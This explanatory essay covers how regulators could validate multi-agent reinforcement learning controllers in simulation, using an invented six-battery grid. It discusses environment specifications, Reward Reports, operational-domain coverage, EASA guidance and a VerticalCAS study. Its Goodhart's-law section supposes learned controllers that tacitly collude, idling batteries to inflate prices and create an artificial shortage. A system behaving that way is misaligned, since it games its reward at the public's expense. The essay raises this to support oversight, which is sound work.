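# Validating multi-agent reinforcement learning in specified simulated environments before regulatory approval

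## What is being proposed?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-making programs, by trial and reward, in an environment they share. Researchers have applied it to traffic lights, strategy games and electricity markets, often in simulation. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues asked what designers ought to show before such programs are used in power grids, roads and other systems that many people depend on. They proposed, among other things, that designers should state the number and types of simulated environments they use, and the range of situations these cover, so that regulators can validate the learned behaviour before deployment.

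### One battery, then six

Suppose six companies each own a large battery on one regional power grid. A battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and each company leaves the timing to a learned controller. One of the six, the applicant, is asking the regulator to approve its controller. This example is invented, but *Modeling Stochastic Multi-Agent Interaction in Intraday Battery Energy Storage Dispatch* (2026) treats a similar case mathematically. In that case, several operators on one grid each choose a charging rate to earn as much as possible, and prices respond to what the batteries do.

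Every few minutes, the applicant's controller takes in observations (the price, the forecast demand and the charge left in the battery) and picks an action, which is how fast to charge or discharge. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the observations. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a single number that scores the result, here revenue minus an allowance for battery wear. Training means trying actions, recording the rewards and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward over time.

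Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to specify the correct action for each situation, such as the charging rate on a windy day. Gilbert and colleagues contrast this with a thermostat, whose rule an engineer designs by hand. However, a policy can be optimal for the environment as its designers specified it and still miss the purpose of the real system. *MARS-DA* (2026), a paper on bidding in power markets, reports that classical methods work well when the market model is well defined but adapt poorly when the strategic environment changes. This gives electricity traders a reason to consider reinforcement learning, but most current methods have a related weakness, since they use fixed policies that overfit and struggle when the market shifts into a new regime.

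Companies avoid trial and error on a live grid by training agents in a simulated environment, a computer model of the setting that includes the physics, the market rules, the starting conditions and the other agents. For example, one case study in *MARLEM* (2026) specifies seven agents, a 24-hour cycle, a meshed network with a nominal capacity of 1,200 kilowatts and a market that accepts prices from 35 to 280 dollars per megawatt-hour. It compares a baseline without batteries to a set-up that pairs storage with each participant's hours of generation and demand. All of these settings are design choices, and a policy trained under them will not have encountered a price of 500 dollars per megawatt-hour.

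In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act, and usually learn, in the same environment. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) describes one such simulation, an earlier model called ASSUME, which handles hundreds of agents and produces prices resembling those of the German market.

The underlying mathematical model is the stochastic game, which *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) defines as having $n$ agents, a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, an action set $\mathcal{A}_i$ for each agent, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. A state records what matters at a given moment, such as the charge in all six batteries, the demand and the wind. The agents act simultaneously. Their joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and the state $s$ determine the probability $T(s' \mid s,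 a)$ of each possible next state $s'$ and the reward $R_i(s, a)$ that each agent receives. When $n = 1$, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single learner.

Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone else. The expected return of agent $i$ is then

$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below one, gives early rewards more weight than late ones. Since $a_t$ contains everybody's action, the applicant cannot work out its expected revenue from its own policy alone.

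A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the price at six in the evening is 200 dollars per megawatt-hour, minus one dollar for every megawatt the batteries discharge in total, and the price at nine is 120 dollars regardless of what they do. Each of the six batteries can discharge 20 megawatts for one hour. If the other five wait, the applicant sells at six for 180 dollars per megawatt-hour and earns 3,600 dollars. If the other five also sell at six, the price drops to 80 dollars and the same policy earns 1,600 dollars, while waiting until nine would have earned 2,400. The applicant's best response (the policy that does best for one agent when the policies of all the others are held fixed) has changed from selling at six to selling at nine.

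Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes down what the environment looks like from the position of one agent:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T\big(s' \mid s, (a_i, a_{-i})\big) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

The sum runs over everything the other agents might do, weighted by its probability under their policies. When those policies change, the applicant's surroundings change too, even though the physics of the grid does not. If only one agent learns and the others stay fixed, the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem with a stable best policy, a result that *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response* (2020) treats as well known. When all six learn at once, nothing guarantees that they will settle on stable policies. After a run of crowded evenings, all six controllers might move to nine o'clock, and the grid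 would lose 120 megawatts at six o'clock.

### Goodhart's law with several optimisers

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good once someone optimises for it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this can happen. The measure may differ from the goal, so that selecting for the measure also selects for the difference; the relation between them may not hold at extreme values; the measure may not cause the goal, so that changing the measure does not advance the goal; or an adversary may game the measure.

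The evening price on the battery grid is a measure of this kind, because people read it as a sign of scarcity. In the numbers above, six batteries selling at six o'clock earn $9,600 in total, while five earn $10,000, plus whatever the sixth earns later. If training led the controllers to leave one battery idle at the peak, the price would rise and people would read it as a sign of a shortage that the controllers had created, even though nobody had programmed them to collude.

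In Gilbert and colleagues' version of Goodhart's law, efforts to control a metric may backfire once other agents learn to respond strategically. They argue that multi-agent training could either ease this problem or worsen it. When a designer trains one agent alone, competitors' reactions remain outside the system, and the white paper calls them exogenous feedback. In multi-agent training, each agent learns to anticipate those reactions, which in principle addresses Goodhart's law. But the agents may also respond to one another's policies before a human regulator can step in. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly produced a trillion-dollar market loss.

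They offer no experiment or model for the claim. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to describing a mechanism. In his simplest model, each agent $i$ can push a shared system by an amount $\alpha_i$. Once the total push passes a threshold $a$, the relation between metric and goal reverses, and further optimisation does harm. Each $\alpha_i$ is smaller than $a$ but their sum is larger, so the agents together cause a failure that none could cause alone, even without coordination or ill will.

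The same problem would arise with the batteries if a power line could safely carry 100 megawatts and each of the six batteries sent 20, for a total of 120. A test of any one controller alone would never come near the limit, so six separate approvals, each based on a sound single-battery test, could still allow the line to be overloaded. Manheim also describes deliberate exploitation in the same industry. Where a grid sets prices by a known optimisation procedure, an owner of plants or lines can time its maintenance to move those prices in its favour, as Enron did (legally, he notes).

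None of these cases involved multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Manheim's models are deliberately simplified. They make the danger plausible but don't show how often it would arise. Gilbert and colleagues claim only that multi-agent training "may exacerbate" Goodhart's law.

### What the white paper asks for

Under the proposal, designers should take three steps to contain the risk. First, they should show that the multi-agent approach is viable, using domain knowledge and a comparison with more conventional techniques. The battery company, for example, would have to run its controller against an ordinary scheduling program and show what the learning adds. Second, designers should show that they have ring-fenced losses, so that spillovers stay below the level at which problems spread through the wider system. Third, they should specify the number, types and situational range of their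 simulated environments, "so that regulators can validate the learned behaviors" intended for critical industries.

The white paper makes its request about simulated environments in one sentence and gives no method for carrying it out. It does not explain how to count environments, what makes two of them different in type, how wide the range should be, or what result should satisfy a regulator. Its main contribution is the Reward Report, a running record of design choices. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*.

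Gilbert and colleagues add a caveat that applies to all three interventions. Designers would first need to document and justify the capacity of agents to "dynamically incorporate other agents' policies", which the paper says was beyond the theory of multi-agent learning at the time. Nathan Lambert, one of the four authors, put it more bluntly in his Interconnects summary, *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*: "little is known how learning systems will interact."

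The caveat seems more useful if it is read narrowly, with the emphasis on the word "dynamically". Read strictly, it defeats the proposal, because if the precondition is out of reach, a regulator might as well wait for the theory. Suppose the applicant freezes its policy after training and the test also holds the other five policies fixed. The applicant's controller still reacts to its rivals, because their behaviour moves the price it observes, but its rule for reacting no longer changes. The theory of single-agent decision problems covers that case, and a written specification can in principle describe it completely. If any of the six keeps learning after the test, the specification would have to cover policies that do not exist yet, and the theory for that case is missing.

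### Critical industries, and what "validate" means

The white paper does not define "critical industry", but its examples of energy, transport and finance suggest an industry whose participants share a network. A failure on such a network affects people who had no dealings with whoever caused it.

Gilbert and colleagues' longest example is South Australia's 2016 blackout. Extreme weather and reduced wind output cut the grid's capacity, and the system automatically tried to import power from neighbouring Victoria. This overloaded the Heywood Interconnector, which links the two states. South Australia was cut off, and its whole grid went down. Gilbert and colleagues put much of the blame on market participants who behaved differently from what the system's designers had assumed, under rules that were ambiguous about abnormal conditions. The blackout did not involve learned controllers, but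 it still illustrates the risk facing the battery regulator, because each automatic response made sense locally. The Texas winter crisis of 2021 brought exorbitant charges as well as blackouts.

A fleet of automated cars that optimises its own trips changes the traffic for pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part, and the fleet's operator in effect decides which burdens the public will bear. The flash crash is the usual example from finance, where the speed of trading makes the industry hard to supervise.

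The white paper studies three fields in detail (social media, vehicles and energy), but it pairs only energy with Goodhart's law, and it includes cascading outages among the expected results. Physics largely determines how electricity flows, so that part of an energy simulation can be modelled reliably, but the behaviour of market participants is harder to model. Google mostly avoided this difficulty when it used reinforcement learning to cool its data centres, a project the white paper counts among the technique's first major real-world applications. Google ran its own equipment without rival controllers, and it checked the system's actions in two layers against safety constraints that human operators had set.

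Validation means gathering evidence that a system behaves acceptably in its intended use. The applicant tests its controller in simulated storms, line failures and evenings of high demand, examines the outcomes, and argues that the simulations resemble the real grid closely enough for the results to count as evidence. Even a good argument can lead to a wrong conclusion about how the controller will behave in use.

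Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. An engineer might prove that the applicant's controller never drains the battery below a tenth of its capacity, whatever prices it observes. The proof covers every case in the mathematical model, which no number of test runs can do. But it establishes only the property the engineer chose to state, and it applies to the real battery only as far as the model fits it. A proof that the grid will have enough power at six o'clock is much harder to produce, because it would have to cover the policies of five other companies, which the applicant does not have.

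Regulatory approval is a decision by an authority with the legal power to permit or refuse. The authority considers validation and proofs, but also questions that simulations can't settle, such as who pays for an outage and what risk the public should accept. A regulator could reject a thoroughly validated controller because the grid has no spare capacity that year, or let a lightly tested one connect with a cap of five megawatts.

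## What would a specification contain?

Gilbert and colleagues ask for the number, types and situational range of the simulated environments, but a regulator can't check any of these until the designer splits it into smaller fields. Suppose the applicant says that its battery controller passed 12,000 simulations. The company may have simulated one day in each of 12,000 different situations, simulated a single situation 12,000 times with different random numbers, or simulated 2,000 days and counted each of the six batteries separately.

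### Environments, runs and agents

The contextual Markov decision process offers a standard way to distinguish an environment from a run. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines its state as having two parts, $\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{S}' \times \mathcal{C}$. The context $c \in \mathcal{C}$ is set at the start of an episode (one simulation from beginning to end) and stays fixed, while the underlying state in $\mathcal{S}'$ changes. On the battery grid, the context might include the general level of demand and the delay on the communication link. The underlying state would include the current price and the charge in each battery. Environments are distinct if their contexts differ, whereas runs of one environment share a context and differ only in chance events, which depend on the seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator.

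The entry for one environment can be short. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes the training environment for a task called CartGoal with five parameter values, a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 500 steps. A regulator would want a name and a unit beside each value.

"Number of agents" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the number trained in separate runs or the number acting in the same environment. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses "agent" for one trained individual and "algorithm" for the process that produces such individuals. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm 30 times on a simple maze and found a large gap between the best and worst resulting agents. Those 30 agents did not interact, whereas the six batteries share a grid.

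Patterson and colleagues trace the differences to the random starting values inside each agent and the experience each one happens to gather. If the company freezes a controller after training, both are fixed before testing starts, and the test results describe that one controller. If the company trained again with the same code and settings, it would get a different controller, which the old results would not describe. The specification should therefore identify the exact policy file.

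The specification should also state the length of a run. If an overload ends a simulated day early, 12,000 runs can cover much less than 12,000 days of operation.

### Types and range

"Type" can refer to the model, meaning the equations for power flow or the rules by which the market sets a price. It can also refer to the level of detail. A simulator that advances in five-minute steps can't distinguish a ten-second communication delay from a sixty-second one, so it can't be used to test the effects of such short delays. Environments also differ in whether they represent ordinary operation or an emergency, and in their co-players, the other agents whose actions affect the applicant's result. Each environment needs a label for all four properties, because variety in one doesn't guarantee variety in another. For example, a company could truthfully report testing in many environments if it simulated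 500 different storms, even if the same five rivals appeared in all of them.

The situational range is a list of factors, each with a lower and an upper limit, together with a probability distribution over their values. The limits alone do not settle what a test result means. Write $F(\pi, c)$ for the share of runs in which policy $\pi$ overloads a line in environment $c$, and $p(c)$ for the probability that the specification assigns to that environment. The overall failure rate is

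$$\bar{F}(\pi) = \sum_{c} p(c)\, F(\pi, c).$$

Suppose the controller overloads a line in half of all runs when four lines are out of service, and never otherwise. With the same controller and limits, the failure rate is 10 percent if the tests include zero, one, two, three and four outages equally often, but 0.05 percent if four outages have a probability of one in a thousand.

The distribution also has to specify how the factors vary together. South Australia had extreme weather and low wind output at the same time in 2016, and a simulator that samples line faults and wind independently will rarely produce such a day.

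Some factors change during a run, and the contextual definition excludes them. For example, a line may fail at five in the afternoon, after the controller has set its plan for the evening. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of policies that adapt through memory, calls for the evaluator to specify how conditions shift within a run. The battery company would have to state when outages begin and how long they last, as well as how many there are.

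### Training, held-back tests and other missing fields

A policy can score well by memorising its training environments, so the regulator needs to know which environments the company trained on and which it held back. Patterson and colleagues warn that familiar machine-learning ideas, such as the split between training and test data, are either different or absent in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a usable format, an evaluation protocol that states the training contexts, the testing contexts, any restriction on how training may sample from its contexts, and how many samples it may take. ("Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no period of adjustment in the new environment.)

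The survey notes that if training draws on the whole range of values and the company holds back only some seeds, the test checks for little besides memorising. A harder test uses new values between those seen in training (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Designers can make this choice separately for each factor, and the test gets harder as more factors require extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) has a table that a regulator could adopt almost unchanged. For each environment, it lists one range for training, one for in-range evaluation and one for out-of-range evaluation. The ranges may overlap, but no sampled context appears in more than one set.

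The company should write down the pass criterion before it runs the tests, since otherwise it can choose whichever measure its controller did well on. It should also record the simulator's version and settings, because a software update can change the results even if the controller stays the same.

For each co-player, the specification has to record whether its policy is frozen or adapting, and one word is not enough. The survey on non-stationarity covers policies that have fixed parameters but adjust to their recent history, so a frozen policy may behave differently at nine o'clock because of what it observed at six. This entry should include whether the parameters update, how much history the policy keeps, and whether its memory is empty at the start of each run.

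### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed the Reward Report as a living document, which designers revise for as long as the system is in use. The white paper names three audiences for it: trade and commerce regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations. In their later paper, Gilbert and colleagues divide it into six sections:

- system details, such as who deploys the system and when
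- optimisation intent, which covers the goal, the measures inside the reward, the measures that people monitor outside it, and known failures
- institutional interface, which lists the affected parties and explains how they can contest a decision
- implementation
- evaluation
- system maintenance

The evaluation section comes closest to an environment specification. It is meant to give "exhaustive details" of the test environment, including the underlying model and its parameter ranges, followed by the results, reasons to think they apply to the deployed system, and the standards the system must meet. It has no separate fields for co-players, held-back environments or the number of runs.

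The maintenance section sets a schedule for revising the report and lists events that should trigger an earlier revision, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. A change log records each update and the reason for it.

In one hypothetical worked example, Caltrans, California's transport department, deploys a learned controller at a freeway exit near Oakland. The controller recommends lanes and accelerations to connected cars to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The example uses Project Flow, a simulation test-bed for automated vehicles. All other cars in the simulation are frozen co-players that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the relative speed of the car in front, with some random noise added.

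The invented change log illustrates what such a simulation can miss. Six weeks after deployment, the controller was performing worse than the simulation had predicted, and the engineers lengthened the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres to give typical traffic patterns room to form. Officials then noticed that the controller was holding back diesel vehicles. In June, residents complained that diesel vehicles were driving through their neighbourhoods, and Caltrans concluded that the controller was discouraging them from using the exit. The simulation could not have shown this, because its drivers had no other streets to take. The specification lacked a factor (vehicle type) and a co-player behaviour (choice of route).

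The example's triggers cover other agents to some extent. Caltrans would revisit the report after a collision or near miss, and also if the number or capabilities of automated vehicles using the exit changed substantially, or if a new mode of transport arrived whose behaviour was unknown.

A regulator could not rerun the tests from this report alone. The report gives the reward formula with its constants, the size of the neural network and the training algorithm. It omits the calibrated values for the simulated drivers, the seeds, the number of runs and the simulator version. It describes a run as 3,600 seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes 18,000 steps, but gives the total as 1,800. An examiner who relied on the step count would simulate six minutes instead of an hour. The report also describes the system's behaviour as within "desired thresholds" but gives no figures for most of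 them.

An engineer could build a similar simulation from this description, but would have to guess some parameters. If the results differed, nobody could tell whether the controller or a guess caused the difference. The example is only a sketch of a hypothetical deployment, and it refers readers to outside papers and a code repository for more detail. The template covers roughly the right information, but a regulator would have to require the files themselves.

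### Defining a family of environments

Writing hundreds of environments by hand is slow and error-prone. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, propose that experts describe a family of environments and let software generate its members. In their example, a fire engine crosses a grid of road, vegetation, water and burning tiles. One expert writes a metamodel, which lists the kinds of things an environment can contain and how they relate. Another expert then supplies an initial environment and defines mutations (such as replacing a burning tile with a road tile), constraints (the start and the goal stay where they are, and a route between them must exist) and measures of difficulty and diversity. A genetic algorithm generates the family by repeatedly varying candidate environments and keeping the best.

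They define the difficulty of an environment $E$ as

$$c(E) = 1 - \frac{P_E}{P},$$

where $P$ is the number of routes that go only right or down and $P_E$ is the number of those that avoid fire. A four-by-four grid has 20 such routes, so burning tiles that block 14 of them give a difficulty of 0.7. The search favours families whose difficulties are spread out.

A battery regulator could use the same structure. The metamodel would contain lines, wind farms, batteries and operators. The initial environment would be today's grid on an ordinary day, and one mutation would remove a line. Liu and David require every environment to be solvable, but the regulator might drop that constraint to see what the controller does when no action can prevent an outage.

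The evidence for the method comes from training a single agent on six small grids. Agents that trained on only one of the five easier grids never reached the goal on the hardest, which is a reason to list environments individually rather than describe them as "similar". The learner was basic, though, and a more capable one might transfer better. The difficulty measure was also unreliable, since an agent that trained only on a grid with a middling score of 0.48 still failed on that grid. Liu and David suggest using generated families of environments for robustness testing but do not try it. They add that languages for describing such families are still needed, because most environments exist only as code for a particular software framework.

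### The applicant's specification

The applicant might fill in the range as follows. All the values are invented.

| Factor | Five levels | Level held back from training |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (% of usual daily peak) | 60, 80, 100, 110, 120 | 120 |
| Wind output (% of installed capacity) | 0, 15, 30, 60, 90 | 0 |
| Line outages (lines out of service) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Price volatility (standard deviation, dollars per megawatt-hour) | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 | 80 |
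| Communication delay (seconds) | 0, 10, 30, 60, 300 | 300 |
| Stored charge at the start (% of capacity) | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10 |

Price volatility needs a careful definition, because the batteries move the price. The applicant can set only the variation that comes from other sources, and the rest is an output of the simulation.

Six factors at five levels each make 15,625 combinations, so the applicant tests only some of them. The remaining fields describe which combinations the applicant tests and how it runs them.

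| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training environments | 1,000 combinations of the training levels |
| Held-back environments | 200 new combinations of the training levels; 100 combinations with at least one held-back level |
| Runs | 50 per held-back environment, each lasting one simulated day |
| Agents per run | 6: the applicant's controller and five stand-ins for its rivals |
| Model and detail | Power flow on every line in ten-second steps; a new market price every five minutes |
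| Conditions | Normal with up to one line out; emergency with two or more |
| Probabilities | Joint frequencies from ten years of grid records for the 200; equal weights for the 100 |
| Changes within a run | Outages begin at a random time and last until midnight |
| Applicant's policy | Frozen, with a digital fingerprint of the file; memory empty at the start of each run |
| Co-players | Two scheduling programs and three separately trained policies, all frozen; memory empty at the start of each run |
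| Pass criterion | Added overloads in at most 0.1% of runs (weighted) for the 200, and at most 1% for the 100 |
| Software | Simulator version, configuration files and full list of seeds |

To identify "added" overloads, the applicant simulates each of the 15,000 test days twice with the same seed, once with its learned controller and once with an ordinary scheduling program controlling its battery. It counts only the days on which the learned controller's run has an overload and the other run doesn't, because counting every overload would penalise the applicant for its rivals' behaviour. Whether 300 environments are enough to support the percentages is a statistical question that can't be settled from the form.

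The co-player entry is the hardest to fill in accurately because the applicant has to guess at its rivals' real controllers. The five stand-ins form a background population, a fixed set of co-player policies used to test a new one. If one rival retrains its controller next month, the guess may be wrong even though every other field is still accurate.

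## How can the range of situations be covered?

The applicant's 300 held-back environments are less than 2 percent of the 15,625 combinations in its table. A regulator might ask for all 15,625 or accept a few dozen carefully chosen ones. The choice depends on which combinations can occur, which matter for safety, and what counts as covering one. Much of the recent work on these questions comes from aviation.

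### From operating conditions to test cases

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate safely. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as a car's speed, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters constrain one another. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. The applicant's table of six factors is a taxonomy without an ontology, because it lets every level of one factor occur with every level of the others.

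Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe how to turn such a domain into test cases. Engineers merge factors that describe nearly the same thing and work out how the remaining ones depend on one another. They remove combinations that can't occur or can't matter, and divide each continuous factor into intervals, or bins. Finally, they count how many of the remaining combinations the tests have reached:

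$$r = \frac{\text{remaining combinations that the tests have reached}}{\text{all remaining combinations}}.$$

One data point inside a combination is enough to cover it. Stefani and colleagues treat coverage as sufficient only when $r = 1$.

On the battery grid, the applicant could merge demand and wind output into net demand, the demand left after wind power. With five levels of net demand, only 3,125 combinations would remain. But the merger might hide a failure, because if the wind farms are all at one end of the grid, the same net demand loads different lines on windy and still days. Stefani and colleagues suggest temporarily refining a merged factor to see whether any new dangerous behaviour appears.

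The next step is to remove combinations that cannot occur. Suppose the grid operator always disconnects customers once four lines have failed, so demand above 100 percent of the usual peak never coincides with four outages. That rule removes 1,250 combinations. Low probability is a weaker reason to remove a combination, and Stefani and colleagues accept it only if the certification authority agrees.

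The width of the bins is a compromise. A wide bin can contain both safe and dangerous conditions, and it would count as covered after a single test under safe ones. But with six factors, halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of combinations by 64.

A learned controller influences the conditions it meets, which makes coverage harder. The applicant can set the stored charge at midnight, but the charge at six in the evening depends on what the controller has done since. Tests could start from all five charge levels and still never reach the evening peak with an empty battery. The regulator should therefore ask for separate counts of the starting conditions and the conditions reached during the runs. Differences like this make it risky to borrow methods from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*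 (2025) adapts AMLAS, an established assurance method, because the method's guidance for supervised learning does not apply directly to reinforcement learning.

### What EASA asks for

In Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to show "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that test data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions, and representative if they follow the frequencies prescribed in the ODD.

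EASA sets no numerical threshold for either property. Its guidance suggests dividing the space of conditions into small cells, and in a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, engineers checked such a division by looking at a plot. For representativeness, EASA mentions standard statistical tests, but Stefani and colleagues found the chi-squared test unsuitable for very large data sets. They turned to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

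$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is the intended share of condition $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share in the tests. If zero, one, two, three and four line outages make up 90, 7, 2, 0.9 and 0.1 percent of real days, and the applicant tests all five equally often, the divergence is about 1.20. Stefani and colleagues regard 0.5 or more as a failure, though this is their own rule of thumb, not EASA's. Equal testing is still a sensible way to reach rare combinations, so one set of tests can't easily be both complete and representative. Of the applicant's two held-back sets, the one weighted by grid records is meant to be representative, and the one with extreme levels is meant to be complete.

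EASA's work on reinforcement learning is at an early stage. The agency proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 of its guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

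EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention systems that keep learning in service. In a discussion paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It suggested that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. These questions apply equally to a frozen policy and do not set conditions for allowing a policy to keep changing.

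### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried their procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to climb or descend when another aircraft comes near. They used five variables to describe an encounter.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft (feet) | −1,500 to 1,500 | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed (feet per minute) | −3,200 to 3,200 | 32 | 32 |
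| Other aircraft's vertical speed (feet per minute) | −3,200 to 3,200 | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach (seconds) | 0 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |

The full table has 55,296,000 combinations. Before applying any constraints, the researchers fixed the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous advisory, which cut the total by 99.7 percent to 192,000. They skipped the grouping step because five variables were few enough, so the study provides no evidence that grouping works, although a larger domain would depend on it heavily.

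They then derived a limit on altitude from the physics. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, and a near collision means a vertical gap of under 100 feet. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest relevant altitude difference is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

With ten seconds left, for example, aircraft more than about 630 feet apart vertically cannot get close enough to count. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit is at least 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. Together the two constraints left 76,416 combinations, a reduction of 60.2 percent. The moving-apart constraint removed about half of all combinations, and the altitude limit removed about a fifth of the rest.

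The test data were 1.97 million rows from the group's earlier simulations. They covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36 percent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that the constraints allowed (2.62 percent). More than two-thirds of the combinations reached were therefore ones that the constraints discarded. The low figures are unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but they show that the number of rows is a poor measure of the range of situations covered.

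The more useful result is a list of the 74,415 combinations that no simulation reached. Engineers can turn each one into a new scenario, run it, and recount the unreached combinations until none remain. Stefani and colleagues describe this process but report only the first pass.

The claim that the constraints discard no safety-relevant combination is convincing for the altitude limit, assuming the other aircraft flies level, but less so for the moving-apart constraint. An aircraft that is 200 feet below another and descending is safe only if it keeps descending. A faulty advisory to climb would send it back towards the other aircraft, and the tests ought to catch such an error.

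The assumption of level flight matters even more. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at full speed, the gap can close twice as fast, and the altitude limit stops excluding anything after about 13 seconds instead of 26. The analysis must also restore the 32 bins for the other aircraft's vertical speed. Much of the saving in this study therefore came from holding the other agent's behaviour fixed.

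### Covering what other agents do

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, varied the behaviour of the other agents instead. In this simulation, an automated car drives along a straight 99-metre road with one to five pedestrians on the pavements. The study compares six types of pedestrian:

- random pedestrians, which pick any available action
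- constrained random pedestrians, which only choose at random when to start crossing
- proximity pedestrians, which cross when the car comes within a set distance
- election pedestrians, which use the same trigger but vote so that only one crosses
- Q-learning pedestrians, which learn by trial and reward
- predictive pedestrians, which plan a path that stays close to the car while limiting time on the road and changes of direction

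Franco-Vivo ran 100 tests five times for each type and number of pedestrians, 15,000 in total. A test was "interesting" if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

| Pedestrian type | Interesting tests, one pedestrian (%) | Interesting tests, five pedestrians (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Constrained random | 5.6 | 29.8 |
| Proximity | 11.2 | 38.6 |
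| Election | 11.2 | 34.0 |
| Q-learning | 16.0 | 40.2 |
| Predictive | 14.1 | 37.0 |

Random pedestrians produced a very wide variety of situations and actions, but the fewest interesting tests. The variety is partly due to the simulator stopping a test as soon as it becomes interesting. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car early, there is less time to record new situations, so the coverage score tends to be higher for tests in which nothing interesting happens.

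Predictive pedestrians scored highest for natural behaviour in both the smallest and the largest groups, but needed about twice as much computation as Q-learning. Franco-Vivo built their planner to penalise erratic movement, which partly explains the high scores. The study compares ways of generating tests. It does not count whether the car passed or failed, and provides no evidence about the safety of any car.

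The battery regulator would face the same problem if the five rivals charged and discharged at random. They would produce thousands of different market situations, but all five would rarely sell at six o'clock, when the line is most at risk. The applicant should report both the number of combinations reached and how often the simulated rivals brought a line close to its limit.

### Every pair in 25 tests

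Stefani and colleagues require tests to reach every remaining combination, but EASA may be asking for less. In a companion paper, they describe one of EASA's objectives, LM-16, as anticipating pairwise coverage, which requires each level of one factor to occur at least once with each level of every other factor. For the 192,000 VerticalCAS combinations, 6,000 well-chosen data points would be enough. The battery table would need only 25 tests, if the rule about disconnecting customers is set aside for now.

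Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of levels, which gives 375 in total. One test includes 15 of them, so no fewer than 25 tests will do. To reach this minimum, number the five levels of each factor from 0 to 4, in the order of the applicant's table. Then run one test for each choice of $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 4, with these levels:

$$(\text{demand}, \text{wind}, \text{outages}, \text{volatility}, \text{delay}, \text{charge}) = (a,\; b,\; a+b,\; a+2b,\; a+3b,\; a+4b).$$

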